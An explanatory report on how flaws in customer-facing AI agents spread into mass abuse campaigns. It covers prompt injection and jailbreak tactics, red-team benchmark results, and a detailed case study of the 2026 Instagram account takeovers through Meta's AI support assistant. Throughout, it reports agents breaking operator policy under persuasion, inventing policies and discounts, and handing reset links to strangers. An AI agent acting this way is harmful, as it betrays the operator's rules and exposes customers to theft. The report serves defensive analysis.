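# How a flaw in a customer-facing AI agent becomes a mass abuse campaign

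## What customer-facing agents are and how a campaign against one unfolds

A customer-facing agent is an AI system that speaks or acts for an organisation in text or voice conversations with the public. It may track a parcel, rebook a flight or pay out a refund. The organisation that deploys the agent is the operator. Operators often buy the agent from a vendor, who may build it on a third company's language model. For example, the British telecoms firm Virgin Media O2 announced in September 2026 that a voice agent it had developed with the AI company Sierra would take some of its broadband fault calls, according to EconoTimes' *Virgin Media O2 Begins Gradual AI Voice Agent Rollout for Broadband Calls* (2026).

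Anyone can contact a customer-facing agent by chat or phone, and some people will look for ways to get more out of it than the operator meant to give. A flaw is any weakness that lets them do so. One person exploiting a flaw usually costs the operator a limited sum. If that person shares a written method that others can repeat, and thousands read it, the result may be a mass abuse campaign, in which many people use the method to exploit the same flaw in the same period, whether or not anyone organises them.

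### How many organisations run them

Estimates of how many businesses use these agents differ several-fold, mostly because the surveys ask different people. The most careful figures are official. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) rests on 9,251 responses from April and May 2026. It found that 19.2% of businesses surveyed had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous year, three times the share in 2024, and that 28.2% of those AI users had virtual agents or chatbots. Together, these figures imply that roughly one Canadian business in twenty has a virtual agent or chatbot. The same calculation gives about one in seven for firms with 100 or more employees. Some of these bots serve only staff, so the share open to the public must be lower.

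Vendors report much higher numbers. Salesforce's *State of Service* (2026) reports that 66% of customer service organisations use AI agents, up from 39% a year earlier, and that 77% of companies with agents use them both with customers and internally. Salesforce sells such agents, and it surveyed 3,075 customer service workers, so the sample leaves out firms with no service staff.

Customers are less keen on chatbots than companies are. Only 7% of the 3,566 customers surveyed by the research firm Gartner (2026) had used a chatbot or digital assistant in their latest contact with a company's customer service. In the same survey, Gartner found no measurable change in the use of company chatbots since 2022. Even so, the 199 service leaders Gartner (2026) polled in the spring reported that AI spending had risen 38%, while overall service budgets had risen 2%.

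Low use by honest customers offers little protection, because an abuser only needs the agent to answer. The risk depends more on what the agent can do, and companies are under pressure to let agents do more. Gartner analyst Eric Keller advises companies to move from bots that answer questions to bots that book appointments, take in documents and update accounts. Strangers can try to misuse each of these added abilities.

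### How an agent is put together

An online shop might have a chat agent that is allowed to send a £10 voucher to a customer whose parcel arrives late. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists a model, instructions and tools as the three core components of such an agent.

The model is a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The shop did not make it and cannot see inside it. The instructions are text that the shop's staff wrote once and that precedes every conversation: be polite, discuss only orders, offer one voucher per late parcel. Tools are functions that the agent can call. Some fetch the shop's data, such as an order's delivery date, and others change something in the world, for example by issuing a voucher.

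In a single exchange, the shop's software combines the instructions, some details about the customer and the customer's message into one text and sends it to the model. The model returns either a reply or a request to call a tool. It cannot issue a voucher by itself, so ordinary software reads the request, runs the function and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool or the conversation hits some limit. That software is the last place where a check can stop a voucher that the model should never have requested.

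Operators surround the model with filters, which the industry calls guardrails. Some are smaller models that classify incoming messages as off-topic or as likely attacks. Others are fixed rules, such as a cap on message length, and some screen outgoing replies for personal data. In OpenAI's toolkit, the filters run at the same time as the main model by default and interrupt it if they find a problem. OpenAI also advises operators to rate each tool's risk using criteria such as whether it can change records, whether the changes can be undone, and how much money is involved. It recommends bringing in a human before actions such as large refunds, and combining filters with proper authentication and access controls.

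Many operators seem to lack that second layer. Salesforce says most customer service agents can reach at least some sensitive data, and in a separate Salesforce study, fewer than half of organisations used measures such as advanced access controls.

OpenAI uses the word "agent" only for systems in which the model controls how the work is done, which excludes chatbots that only talk. Attackers can get less from a chatbot with no tools, but it can still embarrass its operator, as happened in 2023 when a car dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a car for a dollar.

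A voice agent is the same kind of agent with speech input and output added. In the simplest design, which OpenAI's *Voice agents* calls a chained pipeline, one program turns the caller's speech into text, the agent works on the text, and another program turns the answer back into speech. In one of two newer designs, a single model takes in audio, decides what to do and answers in audio. In the other, a live voice model keeps the conversation going while a separate model does the reasoning and calls the tools. The choice of design affects what the operator can inspect. A chained pipeline produces text at every stage, so the operator can store it, filter it or hold back a reply until it passes a check.

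### Why a message can override the instructions

The shop and the customer have very different authority, but the model receives the shop's instructions, the customer's message, the earlier turns of the chat and whatever the tools return as one continuous stream of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Developers insert labels to mark which parts came from the operator and which from the user, and they train the model to give the operator's words more weight. The training helps, though not reliably. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge who is speaking largely by how a passage sounds, even when the label contradicts it.

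This makes prompt injection possible, in which input gets a model to follow the attacker's instructions instead of the operator's. It is named after SQL injection, an attack from the 1990s in which somebody types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why this fix doesn't work for language models. A model predicts the next token without treating commands as a separate category, so prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

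David C advises treating the model as a deputy that anyone might manipulate, and assuming that an attacker who succeeds can do whatever the agent's tools can do. For the shop, the worst case therefore depends more on what the voucher function will accept than on how well staff worded the agent's instructions.

The attacker doesn't have to be the person chatting with the agent. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV that a recruiter's AI system will later read, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. Direct prompt injection, where the attacker types into the chat, is the more obvious worry with a customer-facing agent because the operator has opened the chat to the public.

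### Injection, jailbreak or plain bug

Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that it is different from jailbreaking, although people often use the terms interchangeably. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions. Prompt injection attacks an application, and is possible only if the application combines a developer's trusted text with a stranger's untrusted text. Jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model. The term "jailbreaking" has since widened to cover any prompt that gets a model to produce what its safety training or rules forbid.

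A customer of the voucher shop uses prompt injection when they word a message so that the agent drops the one-voucher limit. Getting the same agent to explain how to make a weapon is jailbreaking, and the shop loses no vouchers from it.

Another kind of flaw is an ordinary software bug in a function the agent calls. Suppose the voucher function never checks whether an order has already had a voucher. A customer complains about a late parcel, gets a £10 voucher, then opens a new chat, complains about the same parcel and gets another. The customer hasn't tricked the model, which followed its instructions both times. A web form that called the same function would also have issued the second voucher.

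The boundaries are not always clear, and security specialists do not always draw them. Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking* points out that OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software risks, puts jailbreaking and prompt injection together in its 2025 list for language models. The distinction is still useful to an operator because it determines who can fix each flaw. Only the model's developer can retrain the model, but the operator can rewrite instructions and remove tools. A programmer can add a missing check to the voucher function in an afternoon, after which no phrasing will get round it.

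### What counts as a campaign

A mass abuse campaign occurs when a method of abuse reaches many people and they use it. They may gain money, free computing, or access. In the Instagram account takeovers of 2026, they gained access to other people's accounts.

A lone attacker can do great damage with one flaw, but the abuse stops if the operator finds and blocks that person. A botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one person's command, is harder to tell apart from a campaign, because in both cases the operator's logs can show thousands of accounts and addresses making the same odd request. The person running a botnet can call it off, but nobody can call off a campaign, because each participant decided separately to join. Blocking the first participant doesn't stop the others.

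A flaw can also go viral without leading to an abuse campaign. In April 2025, users of Cursor, a coding assistant from the startup Anysphere, were logged out whenever they switched between machines. One of them wrote to customer support and got an answer from "Sam", a bot. According to *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* (Fisher, 2025), Sam claimed that each subscription covered a single device, as "a core security feature". No such policy existed. The user posted the reply on Reddit, where others announced that they were cancelling. A company representative corrected it in the thread three hours later, but the story was already spreading. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that co-founder Michael Truell apologised for an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". The company then began to label AI replies to support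 emails, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*.

People in this affair spread a complaint, and nobody was taking anything from the bot. A reader who believed the complaint had no reason to repeat the exchange. The affair otherwise looked much like a campaign, since it involved a fault in a support bot, an open forum, a crowd, and an operator some hours behind.

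A frustrated customer talked the delivery firm DPD's chatbot into swearing and writing a poem about how terrible the company was. This was a small jailbreak, and other customers could in principle have tried the same. Fisher treats both this and the Cursor case as hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model produces with full confidence, but the DPD case does not belong in that category.

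A chatbot's mistake can also become a flaw that people exploit deliberately. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could buy full-price tickets and claim a refund afterward, and a small claims court ordered the airline to compensate him. He had acted in good faith. But if the chatbot had kept giving everyone that answer and someone had posted the question that produced it, other people would have asked the same question, knowing the answer was wrong, to get the promise in writing.

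### From discovery to repair

A campaign passes through seven links. At the voucher shop, with its missing check, they might look like this:

1. Discovery: a customer with a late parcel loses her connection, starts the chat again and receives a second voucher for the same order.
2. A repeatable method: she tries it on an older order, works out which steps matter, and writes three lines that anyone with an account could follow.
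3. Sharing: she posts the lines in a private chat group for bargain hunters, and a week later a member copies them to a public deals forum.
4. Joining: forum readers who would never have gone looking for a flaw try it, since strangers are reporting that it works.
5. Growth: successful readers post screenshots, which draw more readers, and the shop goes from issuing forty vouchers a day to several thousand.
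6. Detection: an accountant at the shop asks why the voucher budget for the month has gone by the ninth.
7. Repair: the shop switches the voucher function off, adds the missing check, and decides which vouchers to cancel.

The private group is a closed channel, which people join by invitation, and the deals forum is an open channel, which anyone can read. The campaign has a quiet phase, when few people know the method, and a public phase, which starts when the method reaches the forum. Time to detection is measured from the first abuse until the operator discovers it, so in this example it includes the whole quiet week, although nearly all the loss comes after the forum post.

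Real cases may not follow this order. The operator may notice the first few double vouchers and fix the function before anyone shares the method, or a researcher may find the flaw and report it privately. The steps can also repeat. If the flaw had been a prompt injection and the shop had only blocked the wording posted on the forum, someone would soon have found another wording, since, as David C warns, there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. The forum's readers would then have had another way to exploit the same flaw.

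## Which flaws can be passed on, in text and in voice agents

The double-voucher trick was easy for readers of the deals forum to copy. It worked on any account with a late parcel, took no more skill than typing a complaint, and could be explained in three lines. Readers lost nothing if an attempt failed, and they knew at once whether it had worked because the second voucher appeared in the chat within seconds.

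Suppose instead that the agent had refused at first, and one customer had worn it down over an evening. She could post the whole conversation, but it would be of limited use to others. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the next person would get different replies, and her thirtieth message might make no sense in his chat. Most readers who tried to copy her would give up well before the thirtieth message.

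A method that depends on luck is hard to pass on for much the same reason. If a trick works one time in fifty, most people who try it will report that it's broken, and discussion of it will stop. This protects the operator less than it seems to, because when attempts are free, a program can make fifty almost as easily as one.

Flaws in customer-facing agents differ mostly in how much of the discoverer's work the next person has to repeat.

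### A missing check behind a tool

The easiest flaw to pass on is one where the user makes an ordinary request and the function behind the agent acts without making a necessary check. At the voucher shop, the function didn't check for an earlier voucher. In the Instagram takeovers of 2026, the missing check was on an email address. Anyone who follows the same steps gets a voucher, or a way into an account, almost regardless of how they word the request, because the function does the same thing every time.

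An operator can write the check into the agent's instructions in one sentence, but the agent may not follow it. Nakash, Kour and colleagues at IBM tested this in a simulated shop in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025). They told agents to authenticate customers before doing anything sensitive, then had a language model play a dishonest customer. OpenAI's GPT-4o broke the rule in 2.5% of conversations and the open model Qwen2.5 in 32%. With four attempts at each task, the dishonest customer succeeded at least once in 7% of tasks with GPT-4o and 47% with Qwen2.5.

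A check outside the model is harder to get past. Li, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Aegis*, built simulated voice agents for a bank, an IT help desk and a logistics firm, and had an AI caller try to get past their identity checks. When the agents could read customer records directly, the caller succeeded 9% to 18% of the time, depending on the model. When the agents could only send queries to a layer of software in front of the records, the caller never succeeded against any of the seven models, presumably because the agent no longer had anything a caller could talk it into revealing.

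### An agent talked out of its own rules

A user's story or argument can also persuade an agent to stop applying the operator's policy on prices or refunds. The user then gets a concession, or at least the promise of one.

On 6 February 2026, the anonymous owner of a small British business asked for help on Reddit's UK legal advice forum. Everything known about the case comes from the owner's posts. According to the Ukrainian news site dev.ua, the shop's website had a chatbot that helped visitors navigate it and could register orders. The owner wrote that the chatbot had answered questions outside working hours for more than six months without trouble.

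Then a customer spent about an hour talking to the chatbot. By the owner's account, the customer got it to show how good it was at percentages, moved on to percentage discounts on an imaginary order, and acted impressed. The chatbot offered him 25% off, later raised this to 80%, and produced a discount code. It had made up the code, and the shop's system did not accept it (Hinojosa, *The Bot Gave Away the Store*). The customer placed an order for more than £8,000 anyway, paid a deposit and typed the code into the comments field. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit, and the customer threatened to sue.

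This was a poor method to pass on. It took an hour of improvised flattery, and the discount it seemed to win in the chat was worthless at the checkout. The chatbot apparently had no function for creating discounts, so it could only write text that offered one.

With such a function, the case might have gone very differently. The customer could have posted the code instead of teaching others to repeat his hour of conversation. Anyone who found a working 80% discount code on a deals forum could use it without persuading the agent. The result of a long persuasion may be very easy to copy even when the persuasion itself is not, and an operator that judges a flaw by the effort of the first person to exploit it will miss this.

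### How often agents break policy in tests

One shop owner's story can't show how common such failures are, so researchers have built simulated companies to find out. A widely used one, τ-bench (2024), gives an agent a written policy, a set of tools and a customer database for an airline or a shop. Another language model plays the customer. τ-bench measures whether the agent completes its tasks within the rules, but the simulated customers don't try to trick the agent.

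Nakash and colleagues tested customers who try to get around an airline's policy. They chose 20 requests that the policy forbids, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket, and ran each four times, counting an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the forbidden action. With GPT-4o, simply asking worked in 42.5% of runs, emotional appeals in 50%, and "Do Anything Now", a well-known jailbreak that anyone can paste, in 35%. The jailbreak did no better than simply asking. It succeeded in six fewer conversations out of 80, a difference that may be due to chance.

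The most successful attack, at 70%, was planned around the airline's own policy. One model read the rules and chose a false claim that would make the request look permissible, such as having bought insurance. Another listed the facts to leave out. Working out which claim the agent accepts without checking takes some thought, but whoever does so can pass it on in a sentence. The attackers could read the full policy, which real customers can do only if the company publishes it.

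Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tested 100 scripts written to extract money or favours from ten kinds of customer service agent, which is closer to a message that people could paste. In each test, one of five models received a single message and gave a single reply. Two of the models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, then judged whether the agent had given in, including in their own replies. Airline support agents gave in about 56% of the time and hotel front desk agents 28%. The rates were 13% to 17% for the bank, car dealer and shopping agents, and 2% to 6% for the three most resistant settings. Each setting had only ten scripts on average, so the ranking may reflect the scripts as much as the industries. The agents also had no tools, so a success was only an agreeable reply, like the one the British shop's customer got.

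A competition with prize money gives a better idea of what determined abusers can do. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition held in March and April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. The paper reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules of 44 simulated deployments, and that more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Attacks through direct chat, which any customer can use, worked in 5.7% of sessions. At that rate, a thousand people with one session each would succeed about 57 times, though ordinary customers would probably do worse than people competing for prizes.

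The organisers then reused 4,700 of the successful attacks against 19 models, which is closer to what happens in a campaign. With one attempt per task, the models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of tasks, and with ten attempts most models broke them in nearly all tasks. The organisers had picked the best attacks, and some of these hid instructions in outside data, which a customer can't always do. Even so, much of the difficulty evidently lay in finding the attack, which only one person has to do.

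Newer models still give way to a persistent customer. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated shop with 33 tools and a policy that explicitly forbade what the customer wanted. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played the customer and couldn't see the policy. In the simplest version, the customer had a goal and some facts but no set strategy. In the main version, it also had a plausible story and a series of tactics to try when the agent refused, such as claiming that another employee had already approved the request. In a third version, the customer began with an unrelated, legitimate request and made the forbidden one only after the agent had handled the first.

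| Model behind the agent | No set strategy | Story and changing tactics | Legitimate errand first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12% | 28% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 34% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22% | 36% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17% | 42% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29% | 47% | 64% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 23% | 48% | 64% |

The percentages somewhat overstate how much the agents gave away, because Hashemi Rad and colleagues also counted it as a failure when an agent resisted the forbidden request but then didn't complete the permitted alternative. The main version has only 17 basic scenarios, from which they made more by changing names and details.

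The errand matters most for the spread of methods. It raised every model's failure rate, by 17 percentage points on average, and using it takes no talent. People can share it as a tip even when they can't pass on the conversation that follows.

These numbers seem inconsistent with OpenAI's own. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of the direct attacks that the company's automated attacker generated, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Developers seem to have made progress against prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a later competition that tested only instructions hidden in outside data, where 8,648 of 271,588 chats, or about 3%, were successful attacks. The rate for attacks of that sort was 27% in 2025, though the models and tasks had changed.

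A likely explanation for the contrast is that a model can learn to spot text posing as an instruction from its operator, but a false story about a lost gift card looks just like a true one. The agent has to check the story against the shop's records or apply the rule whether or not the story is true. A low prompt-injection score therefore doesn't measure how well an operator's refund policy will hold.

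### An agent that answers anything

Some users don't want the operator's goods and ask a shop's agent to do their homework or write a program. If the agent fails to stay on its subject, it answers, and the operator pays the model's developer for that answer. People used the support bot of the restaurant chain Chipotle this way.

The flaw meets every condition for sharing. The method needs almost no explanation, since the user just asks, and the answer proves that it worked. But people gain little from using it, because plenty of chatbots will answer a homework question for free. The reward grows if somebody writes software that sends the agent thousands of questions and passes the answers on to other people, who may never visit the shop's website.

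Instructions to stick to the job don't reliably prevent this. In voice-agent tests by Li and colleagues, attempts to occupy the agent with irrelevant requests succeeded between 37% and 72% of the time, far more often than attempts to steal data or gain extra privileges. Restricting access to customer records, which had stopped the identity fraud completely, made no consistent difference. Li and colleagues attribute this to the models' general readiness to comply. Safety training wouldn't teach a model to refuse a question about algebra, which is out of place only because someone asked it of a customer-facing agent.

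### No limit on quantity or content

The remaining flaw is a missing limit that any human employee would apply without thinking. Without a cap or filter, a user can jam an order by asking for an absurd quantity, or goad the agent into saying something embarrassing to its operator and record it. Text agents can have this flaw too, as DPD's swearing chatbot did, but the best-known cases since then involve voice.

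The fast-food chain Taco Bell began putting AI order-takers into its American drive-throughs in 2023 and had them in more than 500 by August 2025. The BBC's *Taco Bell rethinks AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters* describes a clip in which a customer ordered 18,000 cups of water and seemingly crashed the system. *Taco Bell is having second thoughts about relying on AI* (Ha, 2025) reports that he did it to "bypass" the AI and get a human server.

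The view count most often cited for the affair comes from a different video. In it, a man who is only trying to buy a drink orders a large Mountain Dew, and the agent keeps asking what he would like to drink with it. The Daily Dot's *‘100% valid crash out’* (2024) put a TikTok clip of such an exchange at 7.9 million views in November 2024, and the BBC later found 21.5 million on Instagram. McDonald's drive-through AI, which the company withdrew in 2024, made a similar mistake when it added bacon to a customer's ice cream. Viewers can laugh at such mistakes, but they can't exploit them.

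Viewers could copy the order for waters. It takes one sentence and no skill, has an immediate effect, and gets the customer through to a person. The reports document that huge numbers of people watched Taco Bell's failures, but neither the BBC nor Ha describes other customers repeating the order.

Dane Mathews, Taco Bell's chief digital and technology officer, responded in August 2025 that the company would think carefully about where to use the system and coach staff on when to monitor it or step in. He thought people might do better at busy restaurants. The company also said the AI had successfully handled two million orders. But by July 2026 the technology was in more than 890 restaurants in 38 states, according to Fox Business' *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus*.

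Fortnite offers better evidence of many people abusing one agent at once. In May 2025 the game's maker, Epic Games, added an AI-powered Darth Vader that replied to whatever nearby players said or typed. PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* reported that players got him to use slurs on the first day. Epic said it had released a fix within 30 minutes, according to GamesRadar's *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*. But players kept finding gaps in the character's rules while clips of the results circulated, and Insider Gaming's *Epic is Rushing To Patch AI Darth Vader Slurs in Fortnite* describes the company as struggling to keep up.

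The episode looks like a mass abuse campaign because a crowd of players was pulling deliberate pranks. It is harder to tell how much they copied one another, because none of the three outlets counts the players or traces a method from one player to another. Some players surely had the idea on their own, since trying to make a film villain swear takes no instructions.

The setting may explain why Vader drew a crowd of pranksters and the Taco Bell drive-through, as far as anyone has reported, did not. A Fortnite player can keep trying from home, with friends listening. A Taco Bell prankster needs a car and has to queue, and staff a few metres away can take over the order.

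### Passing on a method by voice

People who copy an exploit against a drive-through voice agent have to say the words aloud instead of pasting them. Their accents and the background noise vary, so the agent may mishear. A video partly makes up for this because it conveys the timing and tone of voice as well as the words, and shows how the agent responded.

The imitation may not have to be good, either. Li and colleagues had their AI caller play five characters, including an impatient customer, a confused elderly person and someone pretending to work for the company. The choice of character changed the success rates by no more than a few percentage points. Live human callers did better than synthetic voices at getting past identity checks, which suggests that quick improvisation still helps there. The agents in these tests ran on models from 2025 and earlier, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5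 Pro, so the success rates may be out of date.

No widely reported case from 2026 seems to involve a crowd abusing a company's phone agent, and the laboratory results are the main evidence for phone lines. The lack of cases is only weakly reassuring, because a phone call takes less effort than a trip to a drive-through, no staff are watching, and a recording of the call can spread as a video does. But a call is duller to watch, and callers may worry that the company can see their number.

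### One model or vendor behind many operators

A method that works against one company may also work against unrelated companies, depending on where the flaw is. If the voucher shop's own programmer forgot a check, the method works only at that shop. If the shop bought its voucher function ready-made from a vendor, every other client using that function has the same gap. A weakness in the underlying model reaches further, affecting any operator that builds on the model without its own safeguard.

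In the 2025 competition, between 15% and 50% of attacks also worked on a different model, according to Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*. Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes one template that an attacker could reuse by changing only the request. It got three of Google's Gemini models to break the rules in 45% to 58% of tasks, and models from Cohere and Meta to do so in 33%.

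The US standards agency NIST found that attacks that beat robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, while attacks transferred less often in the other direction. An operator that uses a weaker model to save money may therefore be exposed to attacks developed against much better ones.

Taco Bell shows the same concentration within a single brand. Fox Business reports that its 890 or so AI drive-throughs use a platform from one vendor, Omilia. A sentence that jams the agent in one restaurant would therefore probably jam it in the rest. It is less certain which software took the order for 18,000 waters, because Restaurant Dive reports that about 500 restaurants received a different system in 2025 that Taco Bell's parent company, Yum, had developed with Nvidia.

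Sharing an agent can also help defenders. Every Fortnite player was talking to the same Vader, so each of Epic's fixes could protect all of them. Companies that share only a vendor can't count on this, because the flaw may be in settings that each company has to change itself. Vendors also often advertise their clients, so anyone who has broken one company's agent can look up which other companies to try.

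## The Instagram account takeovers of 2026 from first use to shutdown

Meta runs one AI support assistant for all Instagram users, so a single flaw in it can expose as many people as a flaw in a vendor's product used by dozens of companies. In the spring of 2026, strangers asked the assistant for password reset links to other people's accounts, and it sent them. Few abuses of a customer-facing agent are as well documented, because US state laws on data breaches required Meta to report dates and numbers that operators usually keep to themselves.

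### What Meta let the assistant do

Meta introduced the assistant in December 2025 and expanded it the following March. According to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, which first reported the takeovers, Meta announced that month that AI support would reach all Facebook and Instagram accounts and would be able to reset passwords. Users had long complained that they couldn't reach a human when they lost an account. A security blog quoted by Krebs on Security (2026) said that recovering a valuable account took weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system.

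Meta also advertised the assistant as protection against account theft. Koebler (2026), in *Meta AI product marketed as "boosting support and safety"*, cites a March blog post in which the company wrote that its AI could stop a takeover by noticing a login from a new place, a changed password and an edited profile. Thieves avoided the first sign by faking their location. MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) reports that Meta seemed to treat a familiar location as evidence of ownership. Meta sometimes also asked for a selfie, which attackers faked with AI.

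When a user who has lost access asks the assistant to email a reset link, the system should compare the address they give with the one on file. Meta admitted in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, that the system had not properly made this comparison. The system sent the link to whatever address the person supplied, and they could then set a new password. The voucher shop's function had the same kind of flaw.

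### Six quiet weeks

The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. Meta has not explained why it dates the breach from 17 April. The bug may have entered the code that day, or the first suspicious reset in the company's records may date from then.

Hackers may have known of the flaw since March. MacRumors and Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* both cite 404 Media for this claim. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) traces it to Telegram messages that 404 Media had seen. All three rely on 404 Media's reporting, so their agreement adds little evidence. The claim is plausible because Meta gave the assistant its wider powers that month. If hackers were already using the method then, detection took two to three months. No warning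 to Meta from before 31 May has come to light.

People who knew the method had a financial reason to keep it secret. Collectors pay for short Instagram names, such as a common first name or a few letters, known as "OG" handles. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, thieves used to get them by phishing the owner or bribing telecoms staff to redirect the owner's phone number. Asking a chatbot was far easier. Krebs on Security reports that the hackers who later published a video of the method claimed to have seized names worth more than half a million dollars in total. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* describes names changing hands within minutes.

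Those values are mostly the sellers' own figures or rough market estimates, and no outlet documents the price of a specific sale. But the incentive is clear enough. Only one person can hold a given name, so everyone who learned the method competed for the same small supply, and heavier use made Meta more likely to notice.

### The last weekend of May

The flaw stopped being a secret in the final days of May. 404 Media wrote on Monday 1 June that Telegram groups for hackers and security researchers had been sharing videos and screenshots "over the last several days". Krebs on Security dates the spread across several Telegram channels to Sunday 31 May. Researchers were also posting about the flaw on X that weekend.

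One video came from pro-Iranian hackers, who wanted an audience as well as valuable account names. They linked to screenshots of images they had posted on hijacked accounts. The accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force both carried pro-Iranian material that weekend. Meta confirmed the hack of the Obama White House account but, according to The Next Web, disputed that it was done with this method, so the most famous account may not be part of this case.

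Meta discovered the flaw on 31 May. It has not said how, but it probably learned of it from the vandalised accounts, which anyone could see by then, or from the videos, which many people were watching. The company told Nebraska that it disabled the assistant the same day and cancelled all unused reset links that had come through the faulty code. It also made the owners of affected accounts prove their identity before they could log in again.

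Ars Technica's *Hackers duped Meta AI support chatbot to steal celebrity Instagram accounts* (2026) gives a different date, 29 May, for an emergency patch. Meta's date is more credible because it appears in formal filings to state authorities. If Ars Technica is right, Meta knew of the problem two days before the date in those filings.

The quiet phase therefore lasted at least six weeks, and the public phase lasted a few days at most before the shutdown. The boundary between them is unclear because a Telegram group for hackers may have thousands of members and still be hard for an outsider to find.

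### Claims that the method still worked

On 1 June, several hacking channels on Telegram reported that the method had stopped working, according to Koebler. The same day, Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, announced that the company had resolved the issue. The next day, more users reported losing their accounts. Members of the same channels claimed that the method still worked, according to TechCrunch reporting cited by The Next Web.

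Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* adds a possible explanation from another Telegram channel, whose users claimed that Meta had only removed the button that opened the support chat and that scripts could still reach the system behind it. Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta, said someone had changed her Instagram password again after the announced fix.

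Meta's letter contradicts the claim about the button, since the company wrote that it had taken the faulty code out of service on 31 May. But Stone's word "resolved" was an overstatement, because Meta wrote in the same letter, four days after his statement, that it "will fix" the check before relaunching the assistant. So on 1 June the company had at best made the flaw inaccessible, and the check itself was still broken. The first document in which Meta describes the bug as fixed is its *Notice of security incident* (2026), addressed to users on 12 June.

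The reports of 2 June are weak evidence that takeovers continued. Some came from people selling stolen names, which could have been stolen the week before. Meta was also forcing password resets on affected accounts, and owners could easily have mistaken an unexpected reset message for an attack. Meta told users in its notice that the breach ended on 31 May. The shutdown probably stopped most or all of the abuse, but only Meta's records could show whether a few people still got in by another route.

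### Whether two-factor authentication stopped it

Two-factor authentication (2FA) requires a second proof at login, usually a code from the owner's phone. News outlets disagreed about whether it helped. MacRumors reported that the assistant appeared to have bypassed 2FA in some cases, while The Decoder reported that attackers had bypassed it "entirely".

Two-factor authentication (2FA) almost certainly prevented takeovers of the accounts that used it. Meta told Nebraska that a thief with a new password could log in only if the owner had not turned on 2FA. The hackers behind the Telegram video admitted that their method had failed against every account with 2FA, and they had no obvious reason to understate what they could do. According to Krebs on Security, even a code sent by text message, the weakest form of 2FA Instagram offers, would probably have been enough.

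Engadget's correction of 10 June suggests how the confusion over two-factor authentication (2FA) arose. Attackers could trigger a password reset on an account with 2FA, but they couldn't get into it. An owner who saw the reset would naturally think that 2FA had failed. The assistant also sent attackers a one-time code. This looked like a second factor, but it proved only that they could read email at the address they had just supplied.

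Wong, however, told her followers that someone had taken over her second account, which had a four-letter name, even though she had turned on 2FA. No other source confirms or explains this, and a single case does not outweigh the agreement between Meta and the attackers.

### How many accounts

The Maine office lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, described this as "at least" the number of people whose accounts were compromised. The figure is more likely to be too high than too low.

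Meta told Nebraska in a letter that it had counted users whose password someone had reset through the assistant, who had no 2FA, and whose account an outsider had probably entered. This gave 37 people in Nebraska, which Meta called an upper bound because some may have been the real owners resetting their own passwords. SecurityWeek applies the same caution to the full total. An honest user who had lost access to an old email address would have supplied a new one, just as a thief did, so Meta's records may not always distinguish the two. This would also have made the thefts harder to spot as they happened.

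The total could also be too low if thieves used the method before 17 April or after 31 May. It probably includes many people outside the United States. Maine and Nebraska together have about 1% of the US population and 67 of the people on Meta's list. If they are typical, roughly 6,700 people on the list are in the United States.

The takeovers affected 20,225 people over 44 days, an average of about 460 a day. The daily number surely varied, since MacRumors reports that takeovers "ramped up" once the method was public. If half the total came in the last two days, thieves took about 5,000 accounts a day then, roughly twenty times the rate of the preceding six weeks. That is possible with software, but Meta has published no daily figures. Nearly all of the voucher shop's loss came after the forum post, whereas the Instagram takeovers before the method became public may have done at least as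 much harm as those after.

The total of 20,225 accounts also doesn't show how many people were abusing the assistant. Most of the accounts can't have had names worth six figures, so some thieves presumably took whatever they could get, and a few of them with a script could have taken thousands. The evidence that many people took part comes from reporters who watched the Telegram channels, none of whom gives a headcount.

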